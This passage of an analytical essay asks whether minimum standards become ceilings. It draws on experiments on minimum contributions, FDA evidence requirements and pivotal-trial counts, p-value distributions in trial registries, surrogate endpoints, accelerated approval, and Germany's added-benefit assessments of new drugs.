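With the low minimum, generous students gave significantly less and the overall average barely changed. With the high minimum, generous students gave about as much as before and the average rose by 2.5 tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that a low minimum reduces some contributions because people treat it as a reference point, and they advise against setting minimums too low.

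However, chance could produce much of this pattern. Even when the rules stay the same, people who give an unusually large amount in one decision tend to give less in another, and people who give unusually little tend to give more. The students who gave little without a minimum did give more with one, well above the required 2. Eight students dropped from above 2 to exactly 2 when the minimum applied, but nine went from 2 or less to above it. The share at the bottom also hardly changed, with 30.6% giving 2 or less without a minimum and 29.2% giving exactly 2 with it. A minimum of 7 would hide some of these swings, because nobody could give less than 7. To separate levelling down from chance, the experiment would have needed a group that decided twice without a minimum.

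In a second experiment, Kocher and colleagues let students choose whether to have a minimum, and one randomly selected member's choice decided for the group. Generous students then reduced their contributions less, and stingy students exceeded the minimum by less, than when the experimenters imposed it.

If people take a minimum as a hint about what is normal, it could also lead them to do more. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* describes an experiment in which some people had more to give than others. It compares minimums that required the same amount from everyone, the same share of what each person had, or a larger share from the rich, and finds that minimum contributions acted as a norm.

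### From students to firms

The experiments show that resentment can cause levelling down, at least among people who were being generous and faced a low minimum. They don't show that firms behave this way, because all the subjects were individuals. Even for individuals, evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed.

In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues found little sign of hidden costs from rewards and punishments in a field experiment with nearly 3,000 households. In *Adverse effects of control*, however, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) found that introducing control into an existing work relationship lowered performance on difficult tasks but not on simple ones. Their subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the drop occurred mostly among those who cared about more than the pay. An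 earlier version of the study, *Adverse Effects of Monitoring*, reports fewer high performers and more uniform results.

Firms differ from these subjects mainly in why they exceed the minimum. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, every unit above the minimum is a gift, and an agent who stops giving saves money. A firm above the minimum may earn money from the extra safety. Suppose that, for the firm with b = 8, customers and fear of lawsuits account for 6 and its managers' pride for 2. If a minimum of 5 offends the managers so badly that their pride disappears, the firm drops to 6, still above the minimum. It would fall to 5 only if pressure from customers or courts also weakened. Managers who cut safety further out of spite would lose sales to rivals and have to explain themselves to shareholders. Firms also deal with the same regulator for years, so they may value its goodwill, a motive the game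 leaves out.

Safety regulation also tends to have features that reduced the hidden costs in the laboratory. It usually covers a whole industry, so no firm need take it personally, and it protects other people from harm. Firms often have a say in the rules through public consultation. However, a regulator doesn't have to meet its own standard, whereas Kessler and Leider's players might have to. An order aimed at a single company is closer to the original game, and so is a rule that an industry sees as an accusation.

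Resentment seems more likely to matter inside firms, among the engineers and nurses who do the work. Looking for hazards that no rule mentions is the kind of difficult, self-motivated work that suffered in Herz and Zihlmann's experiment. If a firm responds to a new standard by monitoring its staff more closely, they may do less of this work even though managers never decided to aim lower. The effect would be hard to spot in compliance records, which cover only what the standard requires.

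## Drug approval records: how much evidence companies submit

Companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States decide how many trials to run, and each large trial costs tens of millions of dollars. The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, so researchers can count the trials companies submitted and ask whether they stopped at the minimum.

### The standard

A company must give the FDA "substantial evidence" that its drug works. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the legal definition, which is evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. In practice this usually means a trial that randomly assigns patients to the drug or a comparison group, so that chance, bias and the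 placebo effect cannot easily explain the result. The FDA judges separately whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Congress wrote "investigations" in the plural in 1962, and the FDA took this to mean at least two trials. The trials it relies on as its main evidence are called pivotal trials. In 1997 Congress confirmed that the agency could accept a single trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as results in a related disease or from a similar drug. Since then the FDA has required at least one trial for some drugs and two for others. Companies usually discuss their plans with the FDA before the large trials begin, and the number of trials doesn't show what the agency asked for.

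Each trial normally also has to pass a statistical test. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing, and it usually has to be below 5%. Half of the chance results below that threshold would make the drug look worse than the comparison, so a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial. Its chance of passing two is 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000.

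### Fewer trials per drug

*Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of new drug approvals backed by at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6% in 1995–1997 to 60.3% in 2005–2007 and 52.8% in 2015–2017. These figures include only approvals with complete data, and each disease a drug was approved for counts as a separate approval.

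Companies appear to have submitted less evidence because less was required, but the mix of drugs also changed. Drugs for rare diseases (orphan drugs) rose from 12.7% to 38.1% of approvals, and cancer drugs from 10.8% to 27.1%. A second trial may be impossible if a disease has few patients, or unethical if the first trial showed that the drug saves lives. The share of new drugs in FDA programmes that speed up treatments for serious conditions also rose, from 34.6% to 64.2%.

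Zhang and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of how much the changing mix matters.

| Share with at least two pivotal trials | 1995–1997 | 2015–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a special programme | 75.0% of 32 approvals | 38.1% of 63 |
| Outside the programmes | 82.7% of 92 | 74.4% of 43 |
| All | 80.6% of 124 | 52.8% of 106 |

If both groups had kept their 1990s rates and only the mix had changed, the overall share would have fallen to about 78%. If only the rates had changed, it would have fallen to 65%. The growth of the special programmes therefore explains between 3 and 12 points of the 28-point fall, depending on which change is counted first. Dividing the approvals by orphan status gives almost the same result.

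Most of the fall came from fewer trials within the special programmes. That still doesn't prove that companies were choosing to run fewer trials, because drugs in these programmes were also increasingly aimed at narrow groups of patients. The programmes are also partly a way of lowering the standard for approval, and companies ask for orphan status themselves.

Among approvals outside the programmes, the small drop in the share with two trials could easily be due to chance. The median number of patients behind each approval more than doubled, from 805 to 1,740, and the share with at least one trial lasting six months rose from 17.4% to 39.5%. These companies were submitting more evidence, though perhaps not voluntarily, since the FDA can ask for larger or longer trials to check a drug's safety.

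More recent approvals cluster closely at one or two pivotal trials. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* (Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues, 2022) examined 49 drugs approved in 2020, of which 28 had a single pivotal trial. The 17 cancer drugs had 18 pivotal trials between them, so 16 had one trial and the other had two. Of the remaining 32 drugs, 12 had one trial, 16 had two and four had more. We would expect this pattern if companies find out how much evidence the FDA wants and run no further trials once they have it.

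Conti (2025), in *The majority of novel drugs approved by FDA*, counted the trials listed on the original label of each new drug approved in 2024 and found that 33 of the 50 had just one. In her drug-by-drug list, 23 of the 26 drugs with orphan status had one trial and none had more than two. Of the 24 without it, ten had one, seven had two and seven had three or more. Extra trials sometimes support extra uses. Zevtera, an antibiotic approved for three kinds of infection, had four trials.

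Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, report a steeper decline, from an average of 3.41 trials per approval in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. They counted some closely related studies as well as the main ones, so their figures start higher than Zhang and colleagues'. Their averages also seem to give more weight to drugs with many registered studies. They found that leaving out one drug with nine trials cut the 2023 average from 2.49 to 1.85, but this would have changed a simple average of that year's roughly 55 approvals by only about 0.1. Their estimate that 69.4% of drugs approved in 2024 had one trial is close to Conti's 66%. They say their data cannot show whether policy changes caused the decline.

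Companies have reason to stop at the minimum because another trial costs money and could fail. In its draft guidance, the FDA warns that a well-run trial finding no effect could cast doubt on a company's positive results. Companies often design trials to have a 90% chance of success if the drug works as well as they hope. An extra trial of such a drug would still have a 10% chance of failing and endangering an approval the company would otherwise have won. Nursing homes don't face a similar risk when they hire an extra nurse. A drug company may still want a second trial to persuade doctors, insurers or foreign regulators.

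### Results near the 5% threshold

An honest company controls how many trials it runs but not their results. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for signs that companies were pushing results just past the threshold. Their sample had 12,621 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,977 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that also includes trials of drugs that never reached the market. The trials were either phase II, which are usually small and test whether a drug looks promising, or phase III, which are larger and matter most for approval.

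Strong results are hard to compare as p-values because they crowd together near zero. Adda and colleagues therefore converted each p-value to a z-score, which measures how far a result lies from no effect, in units of its standard error:

z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. A p-value of 0.05 becomes a z-score of 1.96, 0.01 becomes 2.58 and 0.001 becomes 3.29. If companies were adjusting weak results to get them below p = 0.05, a graph of z-scores would have a spike just above 1.96. Earlier researchers had found such spikes in results published in academic journals.

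Adda and colleagues found no spike in the registry after excluding Colgate-Palmolive, which had entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently by mistake. Including the company would have created a large false spike. Many results were far past the threshold, with 30.8% of all p-values reported only as below 0.001 or 0.0001.

Phase III trials run by companies outside the ten largest showed a jump in the number of results at a z-score of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The excess of significant results continued well above the threshold. Inflated results would have clustered just above it, so this pattern suggests that some smaller companies were leaving failed trials out of the registry. The ten largest companies had no statistically significant jump. Hiding a failed trial carries little legal risk. Narayan and colleagues note that by 2021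 the FDA had issued only four notices for failing to report results and had collected no fines.

In trials paid for by companies, 45.7% of phase II results were statistically significant, compared with 70.6% in phase III. In trials by universities and government agencies, the figure was about 35% in both phases. The innocent explanation for the increase in company trials, which looked suspicious at first, is that companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II, so only the better ones reach phase III.

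To test this, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how much a better phase II result raised the chance that a company would continue to phase III. They then gave more weight to the phase II results of trials likely to continue, to estimate what phase III results would look like if companies only dropped weak drugs. For the ten largest companies, dropping weak drugs explained all but 3.4 points of a 21.9-point rise in significant results, and the remainder could be chance. For smaller companies, 18.4 points of a 25.8-point rise remained unexplained.

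The estimate assumes that a drug will on average get the same z-score in phase III as in a similar phase II trial, which may not be true. Larger trials produce higher z-scores for the same effect, so trial size could account for some of the unexplained rise. But companies tend to continue with drugs that were lucky in phase II, and those drugs will usually get lower z-scores in phase III.

The smooth graph counts against widespread manipulation, especially by the largest companies, but it is compatible with companies doing the minimum. To have a 90% chance of passing, a company needs a trial large enough that the expected z-score is 1.96 + 1.28, or about 3.2, which corresponds to a p-value near 0.001. Actual results would then scatter widely around 3.2, with no spike at 1.96. A company that wanted only to pass would therefore aim well beyond the threshold because it can't control the outcome,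 just as a sewage works aims for 15 when its limit is 30. The trial counts are more direct evidence because companies choose how many trials to run.

### How close generic drugs come to their limits

A company that copies an existing drug doesn't have to repeat the original trials. It gives volunteers both versions and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood in total and how high the concentration peaks. For each measure, the FDA normally requires the 90% confidence interval for the generic-to-original ratio to fall between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is 125% because that is the inverse of 80%.

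A generic that delivered 20% less than the original would almost certainly fail, because the whole confidence interval has to fit inside the limits. Suppose 24 volunteers take both versions, and repeated measurements on the same person vary by about 20%. The interval then extends about 10% either side of the estimate, so the estimate must lie between roughly 88% and 113% of the original. To be confident of passing, the company needs a product closer to 100% than those bounds.

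Approved generics are usually absorbed very similarly to the original drugs. *Comparing generic and innovator drugs* (Davit et al., 2009) reviewed 2,070 studies supporting generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007. The generic and the original differed by an average of 3.6% in total absorption and 4.4% in peak concentration. In nearly 98% of the studies, the difference in total absorption was under 10%.

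So generics do not drift to the edge of what the rule allows, but their manufacturers have little reason to let them. A copy that delivers 90% of the original's dose is hardly cheaper to make than an exact one and is much more likely to fail. The claim that floors become ceilings is about standards that cost more to exceed, whereas a generic manufacturer can aim for the middle of the permitted range at almost no extra cost.

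### One trial by default

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of biological products, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for new drugs. Both have since left the agency. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept that a second trial greatly reduces the risk of approving a useless drug by chance. But they argue that a second trial mattered most when companies were testing substances they barely understood, and that researchers now often know how a drug works and can measure its effects in the body along the way.

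They add that two badly designed trials can be just as misleading as one, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more carefully. Dropping the second trial would save $30 million to $150 million and possibly years of work. The FDA would still ask for two trials in some cases, such as when it is unclear how a drug works or when a trial measures only a short-term effect.

The statistical part of this argument depends on how likely a drug is to work before the trial. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, half of which work, and each trial detects 90% of those that do. With one trial per drug, 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones would pass. If only 50 of the 1,000 worked, 45 of them would pass alongside about 24 useless ones. If each drug had to pass two trials in this second case, about 40 working drugs would pass and probably no useless ones. Almost 30% of companies' phase III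 results in the registry were not significant, even after they had dropped many weak drugs, which gives some reason for caution about how well they can predict success.

A single trial can match the statistical protection of two if it must reach a z-score of about 3.2 instead of 1.96, which it could do with about 20% fewer patients than two ordinary trials combined. In Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, former FDA commissioner Robert Califf made a similar point about the large heart trials he had worked on. A stricter threshold won't reveal a hidden flaw in the trial, such as an unusual group of patients, but a second trial with a different design might.

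Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, objected that the agency already had the flexibility it needed. He thought the plan lowered the expectation of high-quality trials and called it "self disempowerment" in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, published when Makary first described the plan in December 2025. Two FDA officials told STAT that Richard Pazdur, then the agency's top drug regulator, and its reviewers thought the change would weaken their ability to ask for more evidence. Pazdur retired that month and later cited the policy as one reason.

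Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, complained to Al-Faruque that a two-page opinion article was no substitute for a detailed explanation, and asked what data and which staff had informed the decision. Califf was less critical, finding the other factors that Prasad and Makary wanted reviewers to consider reasonable and noting that more than half of approvals already relied on one trial. But he thought the policy needed far more clarification than a short article could provide.

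The FDA gave some of that detail in June, in its revised draft guidance. A company relying on one trial would generally need either strong confirmatory evidence, usually from related trials, or a "highly persuasive" trial backed by early research. A highly persuasive trial would typically measure something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, show consistent results across patient groups, and have little missing data. The FDA may set a stricter threshold than 5% for a drug that seems unlikely to work, or a looser one for a serious disease with no good treatment.

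The agency may still recommend a second trial if the first has too few patients to judge safety or leaves out people likely to take the drug. The company could then propose a different single trial that fixes the problem. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for another trial. Companies can exploit a low default more easily if the regulator has to justify every exception.

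The draft is not binding. The FDA accepted comments until 22 September 2026 (Goodwin, *FDA revises draft guidance on substantial evidence of effectiveness*, 2026), and the final version will replace guidance from 1998.

Approval records can't yet show how companies have responded, because drugs approved in 2026 mostly rely on trials that began years earlier. But *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a column published in Clinical Supply Leader on 3 December 2026, already advises companies to rethink their stocks and contracts because more now depends on a single trial.

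Any effect of the new default should appear among companies that would previously have run two trials. In Conti's list for 2024, 17 of the 50 drugs had two or more trials, and 14 of those lacked orphan status. Prasad and Makary themselves expect the new default to change behaviour, citing research on how strongly people anchor on default options. The registry could show a change early, since companies generally have to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. If phase III trials per drug fall for common diseases, where a second trial is usually feasible, the changing mix of drugs will explain the fall much less well than it explained the earlier decline.

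## Drug approval records: how much benefit new drugs show

A drug can pass two large trials and still help patients only slightly. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but it generally doesn't ask whether the drug is better than existing treatments. A company that wants only approval can therefore settle for a small benefit, or for a trial that doesn't compare the drug with those treatments.

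Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, examined 392 FDA approvals of cancer drugs between September 2006 and January 2023. In 149 of them, the supporting trial did not randomly assign patients to the new drug or an alternative. When companies won approval by showing longer survival, the gains were usually modest, with median survival typically about 13 months on the new drug and 11 months in the comparison group.

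### Surrogate endpoints

Most cancer approvals rest on a surrogate endpoint rather than on survival. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute measurement that is supposed to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. One common surrogate is response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%. Another is progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. Companies can usually measure these sooner than survival, but a drug that shrinks tumours may not lengthen anyone's life. A company can therefore, intentionally or not, develop a drug that improves the surrogate without helping patients live longer or feel better.

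Elbaz and colleagues found that 87 of the 392 approvals, or 22%, were based on evidence of longer survival. Later trials showed longer survival for another 38, bringing the total to 32%. Of the remaining 267, 109 had been tested for a survival benefit without showing one, 130 had no published result from a randomised trial, and 28 were no longer in force.

A trial that shows no survival benefit doesn't prove that there is none. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a real difference. On the other hand, Elbaz and colleagues counted a drug as lengthening life if any one trial showed that it did, even if others didn't.

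To check whether a surrogate predicts survival, researchers collect trials that measured both and calculate the correlation, r, between the drugs' effects on the surrogate and their effects on survival. An r of 1 would mean perfect prediction. At r = 0.7, effects on the surrogate explain 49% (0.7²) of the variation in survival effects. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) cites a review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival. The correlation was 0.7 or lower in 34 of them and 0.85 or higher in only 15.

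The FDA has often accepted surrogates that nobody had checked in this way. Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020), in *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, found 194 approvals based on tumour response or progression-free survival between 1992 and 2019. In 64 of these, the FDA was accepting the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. For 39 of the 64 there was no documented correlation with survival, and for only three was there a high one. (Vinay Prasad, who later helped to announce the FDA's one-trial default, co-wrote all three of these studies.)

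If companies were tuning their trials to look good on a surrogate, later trials of the same drugs should find smaller effects. Wallach, Ciani and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, using drugs approved between 2005 and 2012 for all kinds of disease. For yes-or-no surrogates, such as whether a virus had cleared, the odds ratio in favour of the drug was on average 50% higher in the approval trial, but with only 12 pairs of trials, the true difference could be anywhere from 1% to 123%. For continuous measurements, the 31 pairs showed no difference on average. Some shrinkage would happen even without tuning, because a drug is more likely to reach the market if its first trial overstated the benefit by chance.

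Kemp and Prasad think surrogates have changed which patients companies study. Companies used to test new cancer drugs first on patients who had relapsed, because these patients die sooner, so the trials end sooner. With a surrogate such as progression-free survival, a company can test newly diagnosed patients in about the same time and win a larger market. Kemp and Prasad compare two breast cancer drugs whose trials both took roughly three and a half years. One showed longer survival in previously treated patients, and the other showed longer progression-free survival in patients starting treatment. The comparison illustrates the strategy, but it covers too few drugs to show how common the strategy is.

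### Accelerated approval

The FDA accepts the least certain surrogates through accelerated approval, a route it created in 1992 for serious diseases. The surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial doesn't.

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed all 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open. Only 34 of the 102 converted drugs had lengthened survival in their confirmatory trials. Of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. The FDA had converted many of the rest based on another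 surrogate endpoint.

These results are weaker than patients might expect, but better than the evidence available when the drugs went on sale. Tibau and colleagues graded both sets of trials on a European scale that combines survival, side effects and quality of life. The share of converted drugs showing a high benefit rose from 12% in the first trials to 47% in the confirmatory trials, while the share showing a low benefit fell from 61% to 23%. Much of the change probably reflects better evidence, since 70 of the 102 first trials had no comparison group. Many drugs were evidently better than their companies had needed to show, so a drug can be better than the standard requires even when the evidence for it only just meets that standard.

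### Germany's second test

Since 2011, most new drugs in Germany have faced a second test after approval, which compares them with existing treatment. The test is a graded requirement, so a company gains by doing better than the lowest level, as a carmaker does with crash ratings.

*“Market withdrawals” of medicines in Germany after AMNOG* (Staab, Walter and colleagues, 2018) describes how Germany assesses and prices new drugs. When a drug goes on sale, its maker submits a dossier of evidence. A health institute, IQWiG, reviews the dossier, and the Federal Joint Committee decides whether the drug adds anything to the current standard of care. The committee chooses the treatment used for comparison (the comparator), so a company can't pick a weak one. The decision then informs price negotiations between the company and the public health insurers, which go to an arbitration board if the two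 sides can't agree. Companies originally set their own price for the first year, and now do so for the first six months.

*Results of health technology assessments of orphan drugs in Germany* (Kranz, McGauran and colleagues, 2024) lists the six ratings the committee can give. An added benefit can be rated major, considerable, minor or non-quantifiable. Non-quantifiable means the evidence points to a benefit but can't establish its size. The other two ratings are "added benefit not proven" and "less benefit".

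Of the 139 products the committee had assessed by June 2016, 47% had no proven added benefit, even though Staab and colleagues counted only each drug's best rating. A drug that is only as good as an existing one can still help patients who can't tolerate the existing one, and it gives insurers an alternative when they bargain over prices. Some of the ratings also reflect missing comparisons.

In Germany, companies often stopped selling drugs rated as having no proven added benefit. They permanently withdrew 22 of the 139 products, including 21 of the roughly 65 with that rating, or about a third, and one of the other 74 or so. In ten cases the company opted out by the start of price negotiations, and in twelve it stopped supplies later. Companies withdrew 9 of the 30 products for diabetes and other metabolic disorders, but only 2 of the 38 for cancer.

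Staab and colleagues, several of whom worked for the drug company Roche, worry that patients lost useful treatments. For 15 of the 22 withdrawn drugs, at least one medical guideline recommended the drug or its class at the time of the assessment. But when a guideline recommends a whole class of similar drugs, losing one of them may matter little.

### The exemption for rare diseases

German law treats a rare-disease drug's added benefit as established once the EU approves the drug. The committee still assesses the evidence, but it names no comparator and can't give either of the two lowest ratings. A drug loses this privilege if its annual sales pass €30 million (€50 million before 2023) or it loses its rare-disease status.

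The exemption hides weak evidence. Kranz and colleagues examined 69 drugs that had only the limited assessment. The rating was "non-quantifiable" for 76 of 97 research questions, each covering a particular use or group of patients. Another 20 drugs later went through the full test, and the committee found no proven added benefit in 42 of 78 questions, most often because the company had no usable data. These 20 drugs were mainly ones that sold well, so the results may not apply to the others.

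### Whether companies changed their trials

If the second test changed how companies design trials, more trials should compare new drugs with the standard of care. The limited evidence suggests that many companies kept designing trials for the first test. Kranz and colleagues at IQWiG report that randomised trials support about two-thirds of approved uses of rare-disease drugs, but that these trials often don't compare the drug with the standard of care. Companies rarely run a trial with that comparison after the drug goes on sale. A shortage of patients can't fully explain the missing comparisons, since the companies had enough patients to run a randomised trial.

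The pattern is similar for drugs whose main evidence is a single-arm trial, in which everyone receives the new drug. Kloc, Toumi and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Clinical Assessment in the EU HTA Regulation*, found 141 such assessments in France from 2019 to 2024. Companies had included a comparison with patients outside the trial in only eight. France also grades new drugs, and those eight tended to receive better grades. Of 123 German assessments of the same drugs, 64% found no proven added benefit.

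| German assessments | No proven added benefit |
| --- | --- |
| Products assessed 2011 to mid-2016 (Staab and colleagues) | 47% of 139 products |
| Rare-disease drugs in the full test, 2011 to September 2021 (Kranz and colleagues) | 54% of 78 questions |
| Rare-disease drugs in the full test, 2023 (Kranz and colleagues) | 69% of 26 questions |
| Drugs with single-arm trials, reviewed in France 2019–2024 (Kloc and colleagues) | 64% of 123 assessments |

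(The 2023 figure includes one question on which the drug was worse than the comparator.)

These figures are not comparable enough to show a decline. The first counts whole products at their best rating, while the others count separate uses or patient groups. The last three also cover drugs that are especially likely to have weak evidence. A proper test would take ordinary drugs and compare the trials companies planned before 2011 with those they planned afterward.

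Companies also have reasons to ignore the German test when they plan a trial. A direct comparison with a good existing drug is more likely to fail than one with a placebo, and a failure would be visible in every country. Germany is only one market, and its committee may want a different comparator from the one regulators or insurers elsewhere would accept. A reward for better evidence may have to apply to more of a company's sales before the company changes a worldwide trial.

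The European Union has taken a step in that direction. Since 12 January 2025, companies have had to submit new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, to a joint clinical assessment. The rules will extend to rare-disease drugs in 2028 and to all other new medicines by 2030. Assessors compare the drug with existing treatments and report how certain the evidence is, but they don't rate its added benefit. Each country must consider the report and then reach its own conclusion.

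Kloc and colleagues asked two experts to apply the new guidelines to the 96 drugs in their French sample. The experts judged that 94% of the drugs had too little evidence to estimate their effect relative to a comparator. A joint report will show such gaps to all EU countries at once, but a company will lose money over them only if national insurers respond.

### Confirmatory trials as a form of periodic review

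Accelerated approval lets drugs onto the market under a low standard and re-examines them some years later. This makes it a practical test of periodic review, the scheduled re-examination of a standard or of a permission already given. The re-examination was often late. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that in 2022 a federal inspector found that 104 drugs had yet to complete their confirmatory trials and that 35 of them had missed their original completion dates.

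A company can profit by delaying a confirmatory trial. Suppose a drug earns $300 million a year and has an even chance of failing a three-year trial. If the company starts the trial two years late and the drug fails, the company gains two extra years of sales, worth $600 million. If the drug succeeds, the company loses little, because the drug was on sale all along. On average, the delay is worth about $300 million. A company that is sure of its drug doesn't have this reason to wait. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a proven survival benefit converted faster, in a median of 2.2 years against 3.7 for the rest, though this may be partly because strong effects take less time to detect.

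Some delays are unintentional. Once patients can get a drug from their own doctor, fewer will join a trial in which they might not receive it. Among the drugs that Tibau and colleagues followed to conversion, the median time to convert was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't.

In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be underway before the agency grants accelerated approval. The law also requires progress reports about every 180 days, up from once a year, and gives the agency a faster way to withdraw a drug. The FDA's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), defines "underway" to mean that the trial has begun to enrol patients, has a realistic completion date and is progressing well enough to meet it. The agency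 may want enrolment to be complete before approval if recruitment would be especially hard afterwards.

Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, said he would refuse accelerated approval without such a trial even if a drug looked safe and effective (Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*). Some patient advocates and companies objected that a blanket rule could hold back drugs for rare diseases by forcing companies to invest heavily in surrogates that the FDA might not accept (Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn't Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval*). The draft guidance allows exceptions for some very rare diseases.

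Withdrawals have become more common and faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. When the maker of Makena, a preterm birth drug, contested its withdrawal under the old rules, the process took 30 months. Under the new law, the FDA took seven months to withdraw Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug whose withdrawal was also contested.

The law doesn't explain all of this, since the FDA had begun to remove drugs with unconfirmed benefits before Congress acted. There were also more drugs to withdraw, because accelerated approvals of cancer drugs rose from 8 in 2008–2011 to 34 in 2016–2019 in Chen and colleagues' data.

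In the recent case of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca, most of the time between approval and withdrawal was spent waiting for trial results. The FDA gave Zepzelca accelerated approval in June 2020 because it shrank tumours, and its confirmatory trial of 724 patients reported in June 2026. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on older chemotherapy, though Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects. The company agreed to give up this use of the drug, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September, less than four months after the trial reported.

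The FDA has sometimes let a drug stay on the market when confirmatory evidence was missing or the confirmatory trial failed. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51, for a muscle-wasting disease, although the drug raised a key protein to less than 1% of the normal level and some FDA staff thought 10% was needed to predict a benefit. The maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that two similar drugs had failed their confirmatory trials, but it still plans to seek full approval for them. The FDA gave full approval to Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys even though it missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial.

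Drugs that fall short of the standard for regular approval can also reach the market through accelerated approval, which has a lower standard. The FDA's outside advisers voted against regular approval for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because the evidence that it helped patients was too weak. In June 2021 the agency instead granted accelerated approval based on the drug's effect on protein deposits in the brain, and three of the advisers resigned.

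The 2022 law doesn't cover every promised study. The FDA gave Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, an ordinary approval in 2021 on condition that its maker study the drug's safety further. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the company had enrolled 21 of a planned 300 patients by autumn 2025. The study was supposed to examine liver damage, among other harms, and the FDA meanwhile identified dozens of cases of it that the drug possibly or probably caused.

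### Hard biology and the cost of waiting

Small benefits don't prove that companies aim low. Cancer is hard to treat, and a company that found a drug adding years of life would earn far more by proving it than by hiding it. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that industry experts blame the falling productivity of drug research partly on companies having already dealt with the easier problems. The German ratings offer some support for this explanation, since rare-disease drugs were almost twice as likely to show an added benefit when the only alternative was supportive care or watchful waiting as when there was an active treatment.

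However, companies choose which diseases to work on. In the full German assessments of rare-disease drugs, 45 of the 78 questions concerned patients who already had an established treatment, and more than half concerned cancer, which accounts for less than a tenth of rare diseases. An approval test that ignores existing treatments does nothing to discourage companies from concentrating on diseases that already have them.

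A stricter entry test would also have delayed some very good drugs. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of accelerated approval on older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. It compared early access to cancer drugs approved between 2012 and 2020 with waiting for confirmatory trials. About 179,000 patients received a drug early and gained about 76,000 years of life in total, an average of about five months each.

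The gains behind that average were very uneven. Only 45% of the patients received a drug that lengthened survival, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the life-years gained. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year gained. The cost per life-year was about $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

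Requiring confirmatory results before approval would have spared about 30,000 of these patients a drug that later lost its approval for their disease. It would also have made about 143,000 wait for drugs that the FDA confirmed, although many of those drugs had no proven effect on survival. The wait might have been shorter for the best drugs, because large benefits show up sooner in a trial, but each month of delay would have done their patients the most harm.

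## Pollution permits and efficiency labels: how far firms stay from the limit

Drug approval records seldom show exactly how far a company exceeded the minimum standard, because the FDA partly decides case by case how much evidence to require. Pollution is easier to study because discharges and permit limits are measured in the same units, so a researcher can divide one by the other.

### Water plants far below their limits

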